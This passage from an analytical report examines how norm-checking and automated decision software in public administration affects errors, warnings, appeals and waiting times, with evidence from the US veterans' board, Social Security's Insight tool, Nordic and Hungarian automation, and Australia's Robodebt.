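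A clear explanation should therefore help most when a decision rests on wrong facts and least when it rests on a misread rule. In the second case it could make matters worse, because a letter without reasons might at least have sent the couple to an adviser. None of the nine works reports a comparison between correct and incorrect decisions that would test this prediction.

The closest evidence concerns readers other than citizens, such as the law students who overlooked the planted error in the Catala team's small test. *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) reports an experiment in which even experienced decision-makers failed to find all of an algorithm's mistakes. It concludes that the ability to understand and trace decisions is not enough to prevent wrong ones. A citizen usually has less training than either group, but knows much more about the payment from the mother.

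A cheap experiment could test part of this by planting errors in some invented letters and asking participants whether they would object. It could not show whether a person who is ill or in debt would go through with an objection. That would take a field trial in which an authority randomly sends different letters to real applicants, then checks which refusals were wrong and who challenged them. None of the nine works reports such a trial with benefit or tax decisions, so their results do not show what effect a better letter has in practice.

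These experiments also do not show how citizens would interpret a norm-checking system's trace. The German participants read short letters that the researchers had written, and the loan applicant's explanation was a tidy list of factors. No citizens took part in Verheijen's tests. Steketee and colleagues expect a trace to help citizens decide whether to object, but they did not test this by showing one to an applicant.

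## Experiments on officials who receive checks and warnings

A norm-checking system could prevent a wrong refusal before the letter goes out, but only if officials act on its warnings. Steketee and colleagues did not measure whether their tool reduces errors, and Verheijen's testers worked on invented cases. There is better evidence on an older kind of check, in which lawyers read a random sample of draft decisions and warn the person responsible.

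### Lawyers who checked judges' drafts

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who dispute rulings on their benefits, mostly disability compensation. About 90 judges used to decide some 50,000 cases a year, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. A veteran who loses can go to an independent court, which may uphold the decision, reverse it or send it back to the Board (a remand).

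In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme that drew 5 to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random. A team of full-time staff attorneys read these drafts for legal errors. When they found one, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The random selection makes the programme a natural experiment, meaning one that arises from how an institution works, without a researcher designing it.

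Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether the second reading led veterans to appeal less often and the court to send fewer decisions back. It had no appreciable effect on either. Reviewers had read roughly 30,000 to 60,000 of the drafts, so the estimates are precise and chance is an unlikely explanation.

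One of the researchers, David Ames, used to run the Board's quality review office and had come to suspect that the programme did not help veterans. His suspicion might have influenced how he read the internal documents, but it could hardly have affected the main result, which compares groups that the Board itself had drawn at random.

### A score that suffered when reviewers found errors

The programme was supposed both to reduce remands and to measure accuracy. The Board defined its accuracy rate as the share of reviewed drafts in which reviewers found no error, and for more than a decade it reported a rate between 91 and 95% to Congress and the public. Each error a reviewer raised lowered the rate. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme probably failed because of its design, since the Board could not correct many errors and still report a high accuracy rate.

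In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, two of the researchers report that the reviewers found defective reasons one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. The court also reversed or remanded three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error. The three-quarters figure overstates the problem, since veterans and their lawyers pick the weakest decisions to appeal. The one-sixth figure is more telling because the reviewers and the court looked at the same decisions.

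In the Board's defence, its officials told government auditors that the law does not define adequate reasons, which gives the court broad licence to send cases back. Many remands also come out of mediation, without a judge examining the case. But court officials said that in those settlements the department generally acknowledges that it made a mistake of fact or law or needs more information to decide. The court may be strict, but that alone would not explain why the department so often agrees to a remand.

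The lenient standard came from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. In its 2002 report *Veterans' Benefits*, the agency advised the Board to count only faults that would probably lead to a reversal or remand, and the Board had done so by 2004. It makes sense to leave out clumsy wording and wrong dates, but reviewers then have to predict what a court would do, and nobody checks their predictions at the time. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) warn that reviewers under pressure may grade far more generously than the official standard requires.

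An accuracy rate of 91 to 95% also means that the reviewers objected to only 5 to 9 of every 100 drafts they read. The review had no effect on the rest. Even if judges had corrected every error that a memorandum pointed out, the programme could have changed only a small part of the Board's output. The null result is therefore strong evidence that this programme did not work, but rather weak evidence about how judges respond to a warning, because most of the drafts that needed a warning did not get one.

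Two decades later, the auditors described a programme with much the same weaknesses in *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), a GAO director's testimony to a committee of Congress. Reviewers looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", and a majority of the team and its chief had to agree before anyone sent the judge a memorandum, which the judge could ignore. The Board did not record whether judges corrected the errors, and its officials were unsure that this would be useful to know.

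In the 2022 budget year, the reviewers found errors in 144 (8.1%) of 1,779 drafts from the newer of the Board's two appeal procedures. Curda estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 decisions under that procedure may have contained an error when they reached veterans, though judges may have corrected some of the sampled errors first. Across the budget years 2019 to 2022, the court fully or partly remanded over 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined, so nobody could verify its accuracy rate for those years.

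One defence of such a programme is that it is meant to help the institution more than the individual veteran. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on procedure, states in its recommendation on quality assurance (ACUS (2021)) that these systems are not primarily concerned with correcting individual cases. On that view, the memoranda matter less than what the Board learns from them. However, the Board's officials told GAO that they had not systematically analysed the errors their reviewers found or the causes of the court's remands.

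### How far the result applies to software

Software should have two advantages over a team of lawyers. It can check every draft. The US Social Security Administration's Insight software, for example, can check any draft that a judge uploads, whereas the Board's reviewers read at most one in ten. Software also checks the hundredth case of the day in the same way as the first.

Timing may matter just as much. A memorandum reached the judge after the draft was complete, and a judge deciding 25 to 30 cases a week, each with perhaps thousands of pages of evidence, had little time to reopen it. The Amsterdam prototype warns users when they click. Ho, Marcus and Ray read the research on performance management as favouring feedback while a decision is still in progress. They cite a field study in which health inspectors visited premises together and reviewed each other's work, which made the inspections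 more accurate and consistent. The method takes time, though, and colleagues can agree on the same wrong reading of the rules.

Software can also detect fewer kinds of error than a lawyer can. In the Board's newer procedure, from 2020 to 2022, 31% of the errors that reviewers found were unnecessary remands to the first office. Another 14% were issues, and 12% were arguments, that the judge had failed to address. A norm-checking system could catch a neglected issue if someone had entered it in the file. It could do much less about the court's complaints, because about three-quarters of the reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanation, which only a reader can judge.

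The conflict between scoring and correcting could arise with norm-checking software in almost the same form. If Amsterdam reported the share of tax remission cases without a violation, the staff who maintain the rules would have a reason to leave out norms that officials often break, such as the deadline missing from the published model. An outsider can at least read published encoded rules and see that the deadline is absent, whereas nobody could see how generously one of the Board's reviewers had read a draft.

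The result may also be less favorable than it would be in an ordinary tax office. Judges at the Board have the final say on their decisions, and GAO's recommendations on consistency drew objections about judicial independence. A city, by contrast, can instruct its tax officials to deal with every warning, though whether this would help depends on how officials weigh advice they have been told to take seriously.

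### Officials who follow advice and officials who ignore it

The usual fear about such instructions is automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. Researchers tested for this by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, and a second experiment gave the same result.

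This result is only partly reassuring. People trusted an algorithm no more than they trusted an expert, but the comparison does not show whether they trusted both too much. An official who defers to a mistaken software warning, as they would to a mistaken senior colleague, still sends out a wrong decision.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype selective adherence. When they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, they again found no automation bias, and they found no selective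 adherence either. The scandal may have made the officials careful about discrimination, in which case the effect could return as memories fade.

Selective adherence is a problem for a tool that relies on soft enforcement, because the official decides which warnings to override. Two couples might both have an income slightly above the limit and similar debts. If the official overrides the warning for the couple who seem respectable and obeys it for the other, the city treats them differently even though the software gave the same warning for both. An authority could look for this by comparing how often officials override the same warning for different groups of applicants.

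Professionals in an experiment for the European Commission were no better at telling good advice from bad. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany a hiring or lending task and recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or biased. The participants were familiar with this kind of decision, but none took part as a public official.

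The Commission's early summary, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reports that the participants largely ignored the AI's advice. Its later account (EU Policy Lab, 2025) emphasises that these human supervisors were as likely to follow the system when its designers had not programmed it for fairness as when they had, and that the fair version reduced gender bias without removing it. The two accounts are compatible, because if most people mostly make their own decisions, they will follow good and bad advice at about the same modest rate.

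In *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials about the algorithmic tools they use at work. Most often they said they combined the tool with their own judgment. Some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, because people rarely describe themselves as simply following a tool. Still, how often officials reported ignoring the tools is consistent with the Commission's early summary.

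None of this work used a warning about a legal rule. An official can check such a warning by looking up the article behind it and seeing whether it applies, whereas nobody in the office can check a forecast of how a teacher will perform. This helps in practice only if the tool names the article, which the Amsterdam prototype does not yet do.

### The arithmetic of false warnings

Whether officials should follow a warning depends on how often the warnings are right, which can be less than half the time even for a good checker. Suppose officials write 1,000 draft decisions, of which 100 contain an error. The checker flags 80 of those 100, but it also flags 90 of the 900 sound drafts, so only 80 of its 170 warnings are right.

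The officials therefore see 80 + 90 = 170 warnings, of which 80, or 47%, are correct. More than half of the warnings are false, even though the tool catches four errors in five and clears nine sound drafts in ten. This happens because there are nine times as many sound drafts as faulty ones, so a small error rate among the sound drafts produces many false warnings.

A formal checker applies rules exactly, but it can still flag a lawful decision if the developer left out a hardship clause, the official typed an income into the wrong field, or an open case still uses last year's limit.

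The effect of the 170 warnings depends on how officials respond to them. The table is based on the assumptions that an official who reads a warning carefully always judges it correctly, and that one who follows a false warning without reading it makes a correct decision wrong.

| What officials do with the warnings | Original errors that remain | Sound drafts they spoil | Wrong decisions in total |
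|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all of them | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Read every one with care | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Read half with care and dismiss the rest | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Follow every one without reading it | 20 | 90 | 110 |

Officials who obey the tool blindly make more wrong decisions than officials who switch it off. That row assumes that every false warning an official obeys leads to a wrong decision, which is harsh, because some only cause an unnecessary step, such as a second hearing. But a false warning that an applicant earns too much can lead the official to refuse the remission.

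Careful reading is clearly worth the effort for the authority. At ten minutes a warning, the 170 take about 28 hours, or 21 minutes for each real error, far less than a reconsideration or an appeal takes. But 15 of those 28 hours go on drafts that had nothing wrong with them, and after a few weeks the individual official has learned that a warning is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. With a pile of cases waiting, the official is tempted to stop reading the warnings.

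The absence of a warning also affects attention. Of the 830 drafts that the checker does not flag, 20 contain an error, or about one in 42. An official who takes the lack of a warning as approval will not look for those errors, which are likely to include the wrong facts and wrong qualifications that a formal checker cannot detect. If the official would have found some of them without the tool, the table's figure of 20 is too optimistic.

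As officials make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the checker's warnings are wrong, even though the software has not changed. Suppose the officials learn from the tool and the number of faulty drafts falls from 100 to 50. The checker now catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 30% of its warnings are right. With 20 faulty drafts, 14% are right. The warnings become more of a nuisance, and a manager who looked only at how often officials dismiss them might conclude that the officials had become careless.

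The best remedy is usually to find out which rules cause the false warnings. Suppose 60 of the 90 come from a single check on the income limit, because nobody has encoded the hardship clause. Suppose also that this check catches only 5 of the 80 real errors. If the city switches it off until a developer adds the clause, officials get 105 warnings, of which 75 are right. They no longer get warnings about five real errors, but the share of correct warnings rises from 47% to 71%.

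The Board of Veterans' Appeals chose the opposite balance from the invented checker. Its reviewers flagged only undebatable errors, so they raised few objections that a judge could call unfounded. Board officials told GAO that they received about one request a month to reconsider a finding, while the reviewers found 12 faulty drafts a month in the newer procedure alone. The low number of requests is only a rough sign of agreement, since a judge who disagreed could do nothing instead of writing to the reviewers within five business days. Limiting the review to undebatable errors kept false alarms low, but it also meant that the reviewers missed most of what the court later found.

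### Blocking, warning and asking for a reason

A tool that blocks a step takes the choice away from the official. In the example, a block that nobody could lift would stop all 80 errors that the checker detects, but also all 90 sound drafts that it flags by mistake. Blocking is therefore unsuitable for an income limit with exceptions, but acceptable for a rule that has none and that software can check without mistakes. For example, nobody is worse off when the system blocks a refusal letter that does not tell the applicant where and by when to appeal.

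When a tool only warns, sound drafts stay unchanged as long as officials trust their own judgment, but the tool works only if they pay attention to its warnings. The Board's memoranda were warnings of this kind until recently. Judges did not have to reply, and nobody kept track of what they did.

The Board has gone slightly further by requiring judges to answer. According to GAO's page on *VA Disability Benefits* (2023, since updated), a procedure from December 2024 gives judges ten days to state whether they will correct the error. The Board calculates a compliance rate from the answers and reports that it has been high. This is the closest available comparison between a bare warning and a compulsory reply, but it is weak. The Board has no rate from before the change, the answers record what judges say they have done or will do, and the reviewers still decide which errors to raise.

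Court outcomes show no improvement so far. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, an article by a law firm that represents veterans, reports that the court returns about 80% of the decisions it reviews, in line with earlier years. Appeals take time, so many of those decisions probably predate the new procedure. A more basic obstacle is that a compulsory reply can only help with errors that someone has flagged.

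If officials must give a full written justification to override the warning, they have to explain their reasons instead of only answering yes or no. This slows down officials who would otherwise click through, and it gives the authority a record of exceptions. If 60 explanations in a year mention the same hardship clause, a developer knows which rule to repair. A supervisor can also use the explanations to distinguish a justified exception from a slip, which is not possible with the confirmation prompt in the Amsterdam tool.

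However, officials have to write a paragraph only when they override a warning. At five minutes each, overriding the 90 false warnings would take seven and a half hours of writing, all of it by officials who were right. Under time pressure, some would give in and change a sound decision, which moves the office towards the bottom row of the table. Others would paste in the same sentence every time. Asking for a short reason whether or not the official follows the warning would remove the incentive to obey, although it doubles the amount of writing.

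The published Amsterdam model flags forbidden approvals but not wrongful refusals, so any pressure to comply with its warnings, whether from habit, a compliance rate or a compulsory text box, pushes officials towards refusing. The official could refuse the couple with an income of 1,650 and a large debt in one click, but would have to write a paragraph to justify helping them.

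## Speed, errors and appeals in systems already in use

The US Social Security Administration has used Insight, its software for checking decisions on disability benefits, since 2017. Few tools like it have run for so long on real cases. The agency receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). If a state office refuses a claim, the claimant can ask it to reconsider, then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then go to the agency's Appeals Council, and finally to the federal courts.

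### What Insight checks

An adult's claim depends on up to five questions, which officials answer in a fixed order:

1. Does the claimant earn more than a set amount from work? If so, the agency refuses the claim.
2. Does the claimant have a severe impairment that will last at least a year or lead to death? If not, the agency refuses.
3. Is the impairment as serious as one on the agency's list? If so, the claimant qualifies.
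4. If not, can the claimant still do their previous work? If so, the agency refuses.
5. Can the claimant do any other work, given their age, education and experience? If not, they qualify.

Judges and their staff write decisions from templates that follow this order, so a program can find each answer fairly easily. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022), Insight extracts the findings and reasons from a draft, adds data the agency already holds, and runs about 30 checks for breaches of policy and contradictions within the draft. Some checks are fixed rules, and others are statistical models trained on labelled decisions. For example, if a draft cites a rule for people of a certain age, a check can compare that age with the claimant's date of birth.

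Insight's warnings link to the relevant policy, a feature the Amsterdam prototype does not yet have. Insight does not propose corrections, and staff see an on-screen reminder to treat each warning as a starting point for their own analysis.

An eFLINT model follows a case step by step, whereas Insight checks a text that someone has already written. Insight can flag a draft that contradicts itself, but it would probably miss the error if a judge misread a medical report and then reasoned consistently from the misreading.

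The developers could build on years of preparation by the office that supports the Appeals Council. The office had made hundreds of changes to its procedural manual, partly to replace vague instructions. It had also analysed why cases came back, and concluded that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result. That is encouraging for norm-checking, because warnings help most with inadvertent errors. But this is the office's own diagnosis, and such errors alone can hardly explain the differences between judges. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that for many years some judges granted benefits in 10% of their cases and others in 90%.

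### What the agency measured

The Appeals Council's analysts, who review judges' decisions and recommend what to do with them, got Insight first. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, gives the results of an agency study of about 50,000 of their cases from the first five months in which all the analysts could use the software. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not, and took 4.7 fewer days. Their superiors returned 12.6% of the cases handled with Insight because of quality problems, compared with 21.5% of those handled without it.

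These differences are large, but using the software was voluntary, and analysts used it in only 55 to 60% of cases. The more careful analysts may have used it more often. Suppose superiors return 5% of careful analysts' cases and 28% of hurried analysts' cases, whether or not they use Insight. Suppose also that both groups handle the same number of cases, and that the careful analysts use Insight in 75% of theirs and the hurried ones in 40%. The return rate would then be 13% for cases with Insight and 21% for cases without it, almost exactly what the agency found. The example assumes a big gap between the two groups, so Insight may well have done some good, but the study cannot show how much.

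Some of the additional recorded errors may also be false warnings that analysts accepted. The lower return rate is only partial evidence against this, because superiors used Insight themselves in about a quarter of cases, and the same plausible warning could have misled both them and the analysts.

A second study covered only two of the roughly 30 quality checks. More than 86% of their warnings were right, compared with 47% for the invented checker in the previous section, but such percentages do not show how many errors the software missed.

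### What the Inspector General found

The Appeals Council's office stopped tracking Insight's performance after the first five months because staff had to update the reports by hand. Judges' offices, which began using the software in September 2017, recorded how often staff ran it (6,636 times between April and August 2018) and which warnings were most common, but did not compare drafts written with and without it. Nor did they track the Appeals Council's remands to judges, although they had been given the software to reduce remands. The auditors therefore could not determine whether it had improved anything in those offices. Glaze and colleagues, who admire the project, also describe the formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands as limited.

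The agency told the auditors in 2019 that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands, because many factors determine whether a case goes back. This was reasonable, since remands should fall if judges' staff use the software to correct their drafts but rise if the Appeals Council's analysts use it to find more errors. The two effects could cancel out even if the tool worked well at both levels. The agency could have compared the errors in decisions written with and without Insight, because the Appeals Council's office already reviewed a sample of decisions that nobody had appealed. The rollout began in five hearing offices and took a year to reach the rest, but nobody compared the offices that had Insight with those still waiting for it.

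The auditors also surveyed staff who had access to Insight, and 302 of 633 replied. Of the 274 who had used it, 74% found its warnings useful and 80% found them accurate. Still, 71 users commented that the warnings were inaccurate or needed improvement. One found several legal errors in a decision that Insight had passed, and another received a warning about a draft that followed the Appeals Council's feedback.

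The two groups of staff had different experiences of its speed:

| Effect on processing time | Appeals staff (204 users) | Hearings staff (70 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 37% | 10% |
| No change | 32% | 46% |
| Slower | 7% | 23% |
| Other answers | 24% | 21% |

One user explained that Insight gave most of its feedback after a decision was complete, so correcting an error meant rewriting part of the text. This extra work falls on the hearings staff, who write the decisions. The appeals staff review decisions that others have written, so a list of possible faults gives them a head start. Officials who use a norm-checking system are in the same position as the hearings staff, so there is more reason to expect fewer errors from such a tool than shorter queues. Earlier warnings should reduce the rewriting.

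The agency made Insight compulsory for the staff who write judges' decisions, but at first only for fully favourable decisions, in which the claimant wins. It planned to extend the requirement to refusals. Checking favourable decisions has some value to claimants, because the Appeals Council's office sometimes reviews them before the agency pays. But claimants whom the judge was about to refuse had the most to lose from a faulty draft, and the check was still optional for their decisions.

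Experts in the Appeals Council's office had written Insight's warnings, and colleagues there had checked them. They knew the material well, but the software spread their reading of the policy, including any mistakes, to every hearing office in the country. Nobody from the agency's policy office, which is responsible for keeping its rules consistent, had reviewed the warnings. The agency accepted the auditors' recommendations to have the policy office review them, to develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals, and to decide whether appeals analysts should have to use it.

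### Insight since the audit

In its inventory of AI systems, the Social Security Administration (2024) describes *INSIGHT*, a tool whose real-time alerts let staff fix problems before a case moves on. In April 2025, the National Academy of Social Insurance described the tool as in use at both the hearing and appeals levels.

Insight's position in 2026 is less clear. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", and its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* offers a downloadable list of current and planned uses but describes none of them. In October 2026 the agency announced that it had redesigned the documents for some fully favourable hearing decisions, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026). If Insight still checks those decisions, its developers will have had to retest it, because it relies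 on the layout of the templates to find each answer.

### Waiting times before and after

The average hearing case took 426 days in 2010 and 543 in 2016, according to the audit. The number of pending cases then fell from 1.12 million to about 780,000 by January 2019. Most of this improvement must have had causes other than Insight, which the agency introduced between 2016 and 2019, because the software reached all hearing offices only four months before the end of that period.

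More recently, the agency reported an average of 265 days for hearings, the lowest in two decades (Washington Examiner, *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*). The commissioner partly credited "smarter technology". Insight may have contributed, but initial decisions had also slowed, from 110 days in 2017 to 231 in August 2024. When state offices take longer to refuse claims, fewer people join the queue for a hearing, so it can shrink even if no one works faster.

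According to DREDF, a US disability rights organisation, the agency also made the largest staff cut in its history in 2025, merged its ten regional offices into four, pushed to move services online and automated more services. DREDF's qualitative study, *Barriers to Disability Benefits* (2026), found that applications took longer and that refusals and errors became more common. The agency says that the average time for an initial claim fell by almost 45 days. The study's interviews and similar evidence cannot establish an average, and the agency's figure does not show whether errors increased. Even if both accounts are right about the cases they cover, neither shows how much of the change was due to the software and how much to the staff cuts.

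The mix of cases can also change the average. The invented office below handles 1,000 cases a month, some simple and some hard.

| Situation | Simple cases | Hard cases | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800, 10 days each | 200, 60 days each | 20 days |
| Software decides the simple cases | 800, 1 day each | 200, 60 days each | 12.8 days |
| The same, but the hard cases get slower | 800, 1 day each | 200, 75 days each | 15.8 days |
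| No software, but fewer hard cases arrive | 900, 10 days each | 100, 60 days each | 15 days |

In the third row, the office can truthfully report that waiting times have fallen by a fifth, although people with complicated circumstances wait 15 days longer than before. In the last row, the average wait falls by a quarter although nobody has changed how they work. A new law can have the same effect, for example by removing a difficult condition in the month the software arrives. A fair comparison needs similar offices that get the software at different times, and separate figures for simple and hard cases.

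### Automated decisions in Norway and Denmark

Norway has long automated simple cases, and its first fully automated routine, for housing benefit, was already running in the early 1970s. Software now makes most tax decisions about individuals, decides more than 70% of applications to the state's student loan fund, and handles most housing benefit applications. These shares come from *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making* (Weitzenboeck, 2021), a study of the laws that Norwegian ministries have amended or want to amend to allow fully automated decisions.

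The ministries expected automation to bring greater efficiency, equal treatment and fewer errors. Weitzenboeck examined legislation and did not measure processing times, so these benefits remain expectations. Greater speed is plausible, since a program can decide in seconds once it has the data. The program also treats people equally in one sense, because it gives the same answer whenever the recorded data are the same, but two households with identical data may live quite differently. Whether errors become rarer depends on the quality of the data and the encoded rules.

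If software refuses a request seconds after it arrives, the applicant has no chance to respond before the decision unless the designers have built in a pause. Weitzenboeck describes the difficulty of balancing automation with older principles such as the right to be heard.

People may not learn that software made the decision, either. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which Norway also applies, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows an exception where the law authorises such decisions and protects the person's rights. For income tax, Norway's tax administration act contains no provision on automated decisions. Only its preparatory documents mention them, and legal scholars think this may be enough for the exception to apply.

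The same article matters for tools that leave the decision to an official. According to European guidelines that Weitzenboeck cites, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Two legal scholars add that a decision remains automated if the official does not actively assess the result. On this view, an Amsterdam official who clicks every dark blue button without reading the file would be issuing automated decisions.

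For *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, Røhl (2022) interviewed 43 policymakers and practitioners across the Danish government who work with such systems, and studied four policy areas in more depth. Røhl assessed automation against nine values, including efficiency, carefulness, transparency and fairness, and found that it tended to support some and undermine others. Its relationship to fairness, accountability and responsiveness was especially complicated.

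Much the same effects appeared in different policy areas, but how well an authority managed them depended on its technology, working practices and organisation. Røhl also found that benefits seldom arose by themselves, while harms often seemed to, and that senior and middle managers were often unaware of the full range of effects. During the research, Røhl worked for a publicly owned IT company that serves the Danish public sector. This gave the study good access, and any resulting bias would presumably have favoured automation, which makes the mixed verdict more credible. Like the Norwegian study, the thesis deals with principles and practices more than with waiting times or error rates, so neither can show whether Danes or Norwegians now wait less or receive fewer wrong decisions.

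### Refusals too thin for a court to review

Hungary has allowed automated decisions since 2017 in simple cases where the data are available, there is no opposing party and the law leaves no choice. For *Automation in Action*, Csatlós (2025) read the files of people who challenged such decisions at the court in Szeged. The sample is small and includes only people who went to court, so it cannot show how common problems are. However, the wording of automated decisions is set centrally, so a fault in one letter probably recurs in many others.

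Some of the cases concern the electoral register. Software compares a voter's application with official records and refuses it if the details do not match. Voters had misspelled a name, put their birthplace in the wrong field or used a different form of a historical place name. The refusal letters did not identify the wrong detail, which would have let many voters fix the mistake in minutes. Voters often found out what was wrong only from the court's decision, after the electoral deadline had passed. The court could do little except confirm that the refusal was lawful and suggest a corrected application.

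In another case, the software ended a family's childcare benefit. The letter listed several possible grounds, such as a child's third birthday or, for a child with a permanent illness or disability, the tenth. It stated that the condition "indicated above" applied but did not specify which one. The parent, whose own situation had not changed, went to court and learned only from the authority's written defence that the benefit had ended because the disabled child had turned ten.

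The decision was apparently correct, and the court could not change it. One sentence in the letter giving the reason could have made the lawsuit unnecessary. The software must have used the child's age to end the benefit, so the reason was already in the system, but nobody had arranged for the letter to include it. As with the restaurant owner's refused bonus, even a rough reasoning trace would have explained the decision.

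Patients can claim the cost of travelling to treatment only if the hospital or clinic records their request. If it does not, the software refuses the claim. The letters in these cases were more detailed than the one about childcare, but more detail could not fix a missing record. Patients had to prove that they had asked, and some offered other patients as witnesses. The law allows a late entry within eight days after a computer failure, but Csatlós found no case in which anyone had used this rule.

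Csatlós found only one automated decision that the authority or a court overturned. In that case, a patient's file wrongly stated that the patient could use public transport. After the patient sent in a medical certificate, officials in the county office asked the healthcare provider about it, corrected the data and paid. In a few other cases, patients who visited the authority in person withdrew their lawsuits after staff helped them apply for a one-off payment instead.

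In principle, Hungarian law requires an authority to give its real reasons in the decision itself. The authority cannot add them later in its defence in court, whereas German law gives authorities much longer to do so. A decision is unlawful if a court cannot assess its legality from the reasons stated in it. In practice, Csatlós found, courts often did the authority's work by piecing together the facts and legal grounds from its defence. People sometimes have five days to ask for a full procedure with an official, but they are often not told this in the letters they receive.

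### Interpreting the number of appeals

The parent in the childcare case appealed against a correct decision because the letter was bad, and many people who receive wrong decisions never appeal. The number of appeals is therefore a poor guide to the quality of decisions.

Suppose an authority makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. One in ten of the people with a wrong decision appeals, and all of them win. The authority then introduces better letters, and two in ten appeal. Successful appeals double from 100 to 200, although officials make as many mistakes as before. As a result, 100 more people get the right decision, but a newspaper could report that the authority now loses twice as many cases.

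The table compares this with two other possible changes.

| Situation | Wrong decisions | Share of wronged people who appeal | Successful appeals | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old letters | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Better letters | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Old letters, twice as many errors | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 1,800 |
| Better letters, and software that halves the errors | 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |

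The second and third rows have the same number of successful appeals, but the authority is serving people better in one and much worse in the other. The last row shows the outcome that developers of norm-checking systems hope for. If the authority looked only at successful appeals, it would conclude that its new software had changed nothing.

The success rate of appeals is no more reliable. Suppose that 450 of the 9,000 people with correct decisions also appeal, and lose. With the old letters, 100 of 550 appeals succeed, or 18%. With the better letters, 200 of 650 succeed, or 31%. If the better letters also persuade half of those 450 people not to appeal, the number of appeals falls to 425 and 47% succeed. The authority could then cite the lower number of appeals as evidence of better decisions, and its critics could cite the higher success rate as evidence of worse ones, although the decisions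 would be the same in each case.

To find out, the authority has to estimate how many decisions are wrong, including those that nobody challenges. It could have independent reviewers decide 400 randomly chosen cases again. The reviewers would need to be as strict as a court, which those at the Board of Veterans' Appeals were not. If they found errors in 40 of the 400, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 13%, or roughly 700 to 1,300 wrong decisions a year. Dividing the number of successful appeals by the number of wrong decisions gives the share of wronged people who get their decision corrected. That share would be about 8 to 14% with the old letters and 16 to 28% with the better ones, so a sample of 400 in each year would be just large enough to show the difference.

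## Cases in which automated rules harmed many people

Statistics from routine operation rarely show whether an authority's decisions were right. A few systems, however, have failed so badly that courts and official inquiries worked out which rule was at fault, how long the authority took to correct it and what people learned at the time. These cases cannot show how often such systems fail, because hardly anyone investigates software that works. But they can help test whether a norm-checking system with a good reasoning trace would have prevented the harm.

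### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services built the scheme now known as Robodebt to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's overview of the official inquiry, describes a method that relied heavily on "income averaging".

Austaxpolicy, an Australian policy blog, explains that benefits for unemployed people and students depend on what they earn each fortnight. The pay data employers sent to the tax office often gave only a total for a longer period. The software divided that total equally among the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit from the result.

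In an invented example with a simplified benefit rule, a casual warehouse worker earns $1,600 in each of four fortnights, then gets no shifts for the next four and claims benefit. The full payment is $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 in that fortnight. His employer keeps him listed as an employee throughout, so the tax record shows $6,400 over eight fortnights, an average of $800 each.

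| Fortnights | Earned in each | Benefit paid | Income the software assumed | Benefit due on that assumption | Alleged overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1,600 | None, as he did not claim | 800 | Not assessed | None |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 500 | 800 | 500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = 150 | 350 |

The software would claim back 4 × 350 = 1,400 from a man who owes nothing. Its calculation would be correct for someone who earned 800 every fortnight, but according to an article in The Conversation, almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, and many people received benefits for only part of a year. The real rules also let people offset low earnings in one fortnight against higher earnings later, which an average cannot take into account.

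The department first asked the man to explain the gap between the tax record and his own reports. If he did not reply or could not explain it, the software used the average. To defend himself, he might need payslips several years old from an employer that no longer existed. Normally an authority has to prove that a debt exists before collecting it.

According to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Robodebt had three legal faults. It used averages in place of actual income, reversed the burden of proof, and failed to apply the correct standard of proof. Carney is not a neutral observer, having ruled against averaging as a tribunal member in 2017. But the Federal Court reached much the same conclusion in November 2019, when it treated such a debt decision as legally "irrational". The departments involved already held data that contradicted the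 assumption of steady incomes on which averaging relied.

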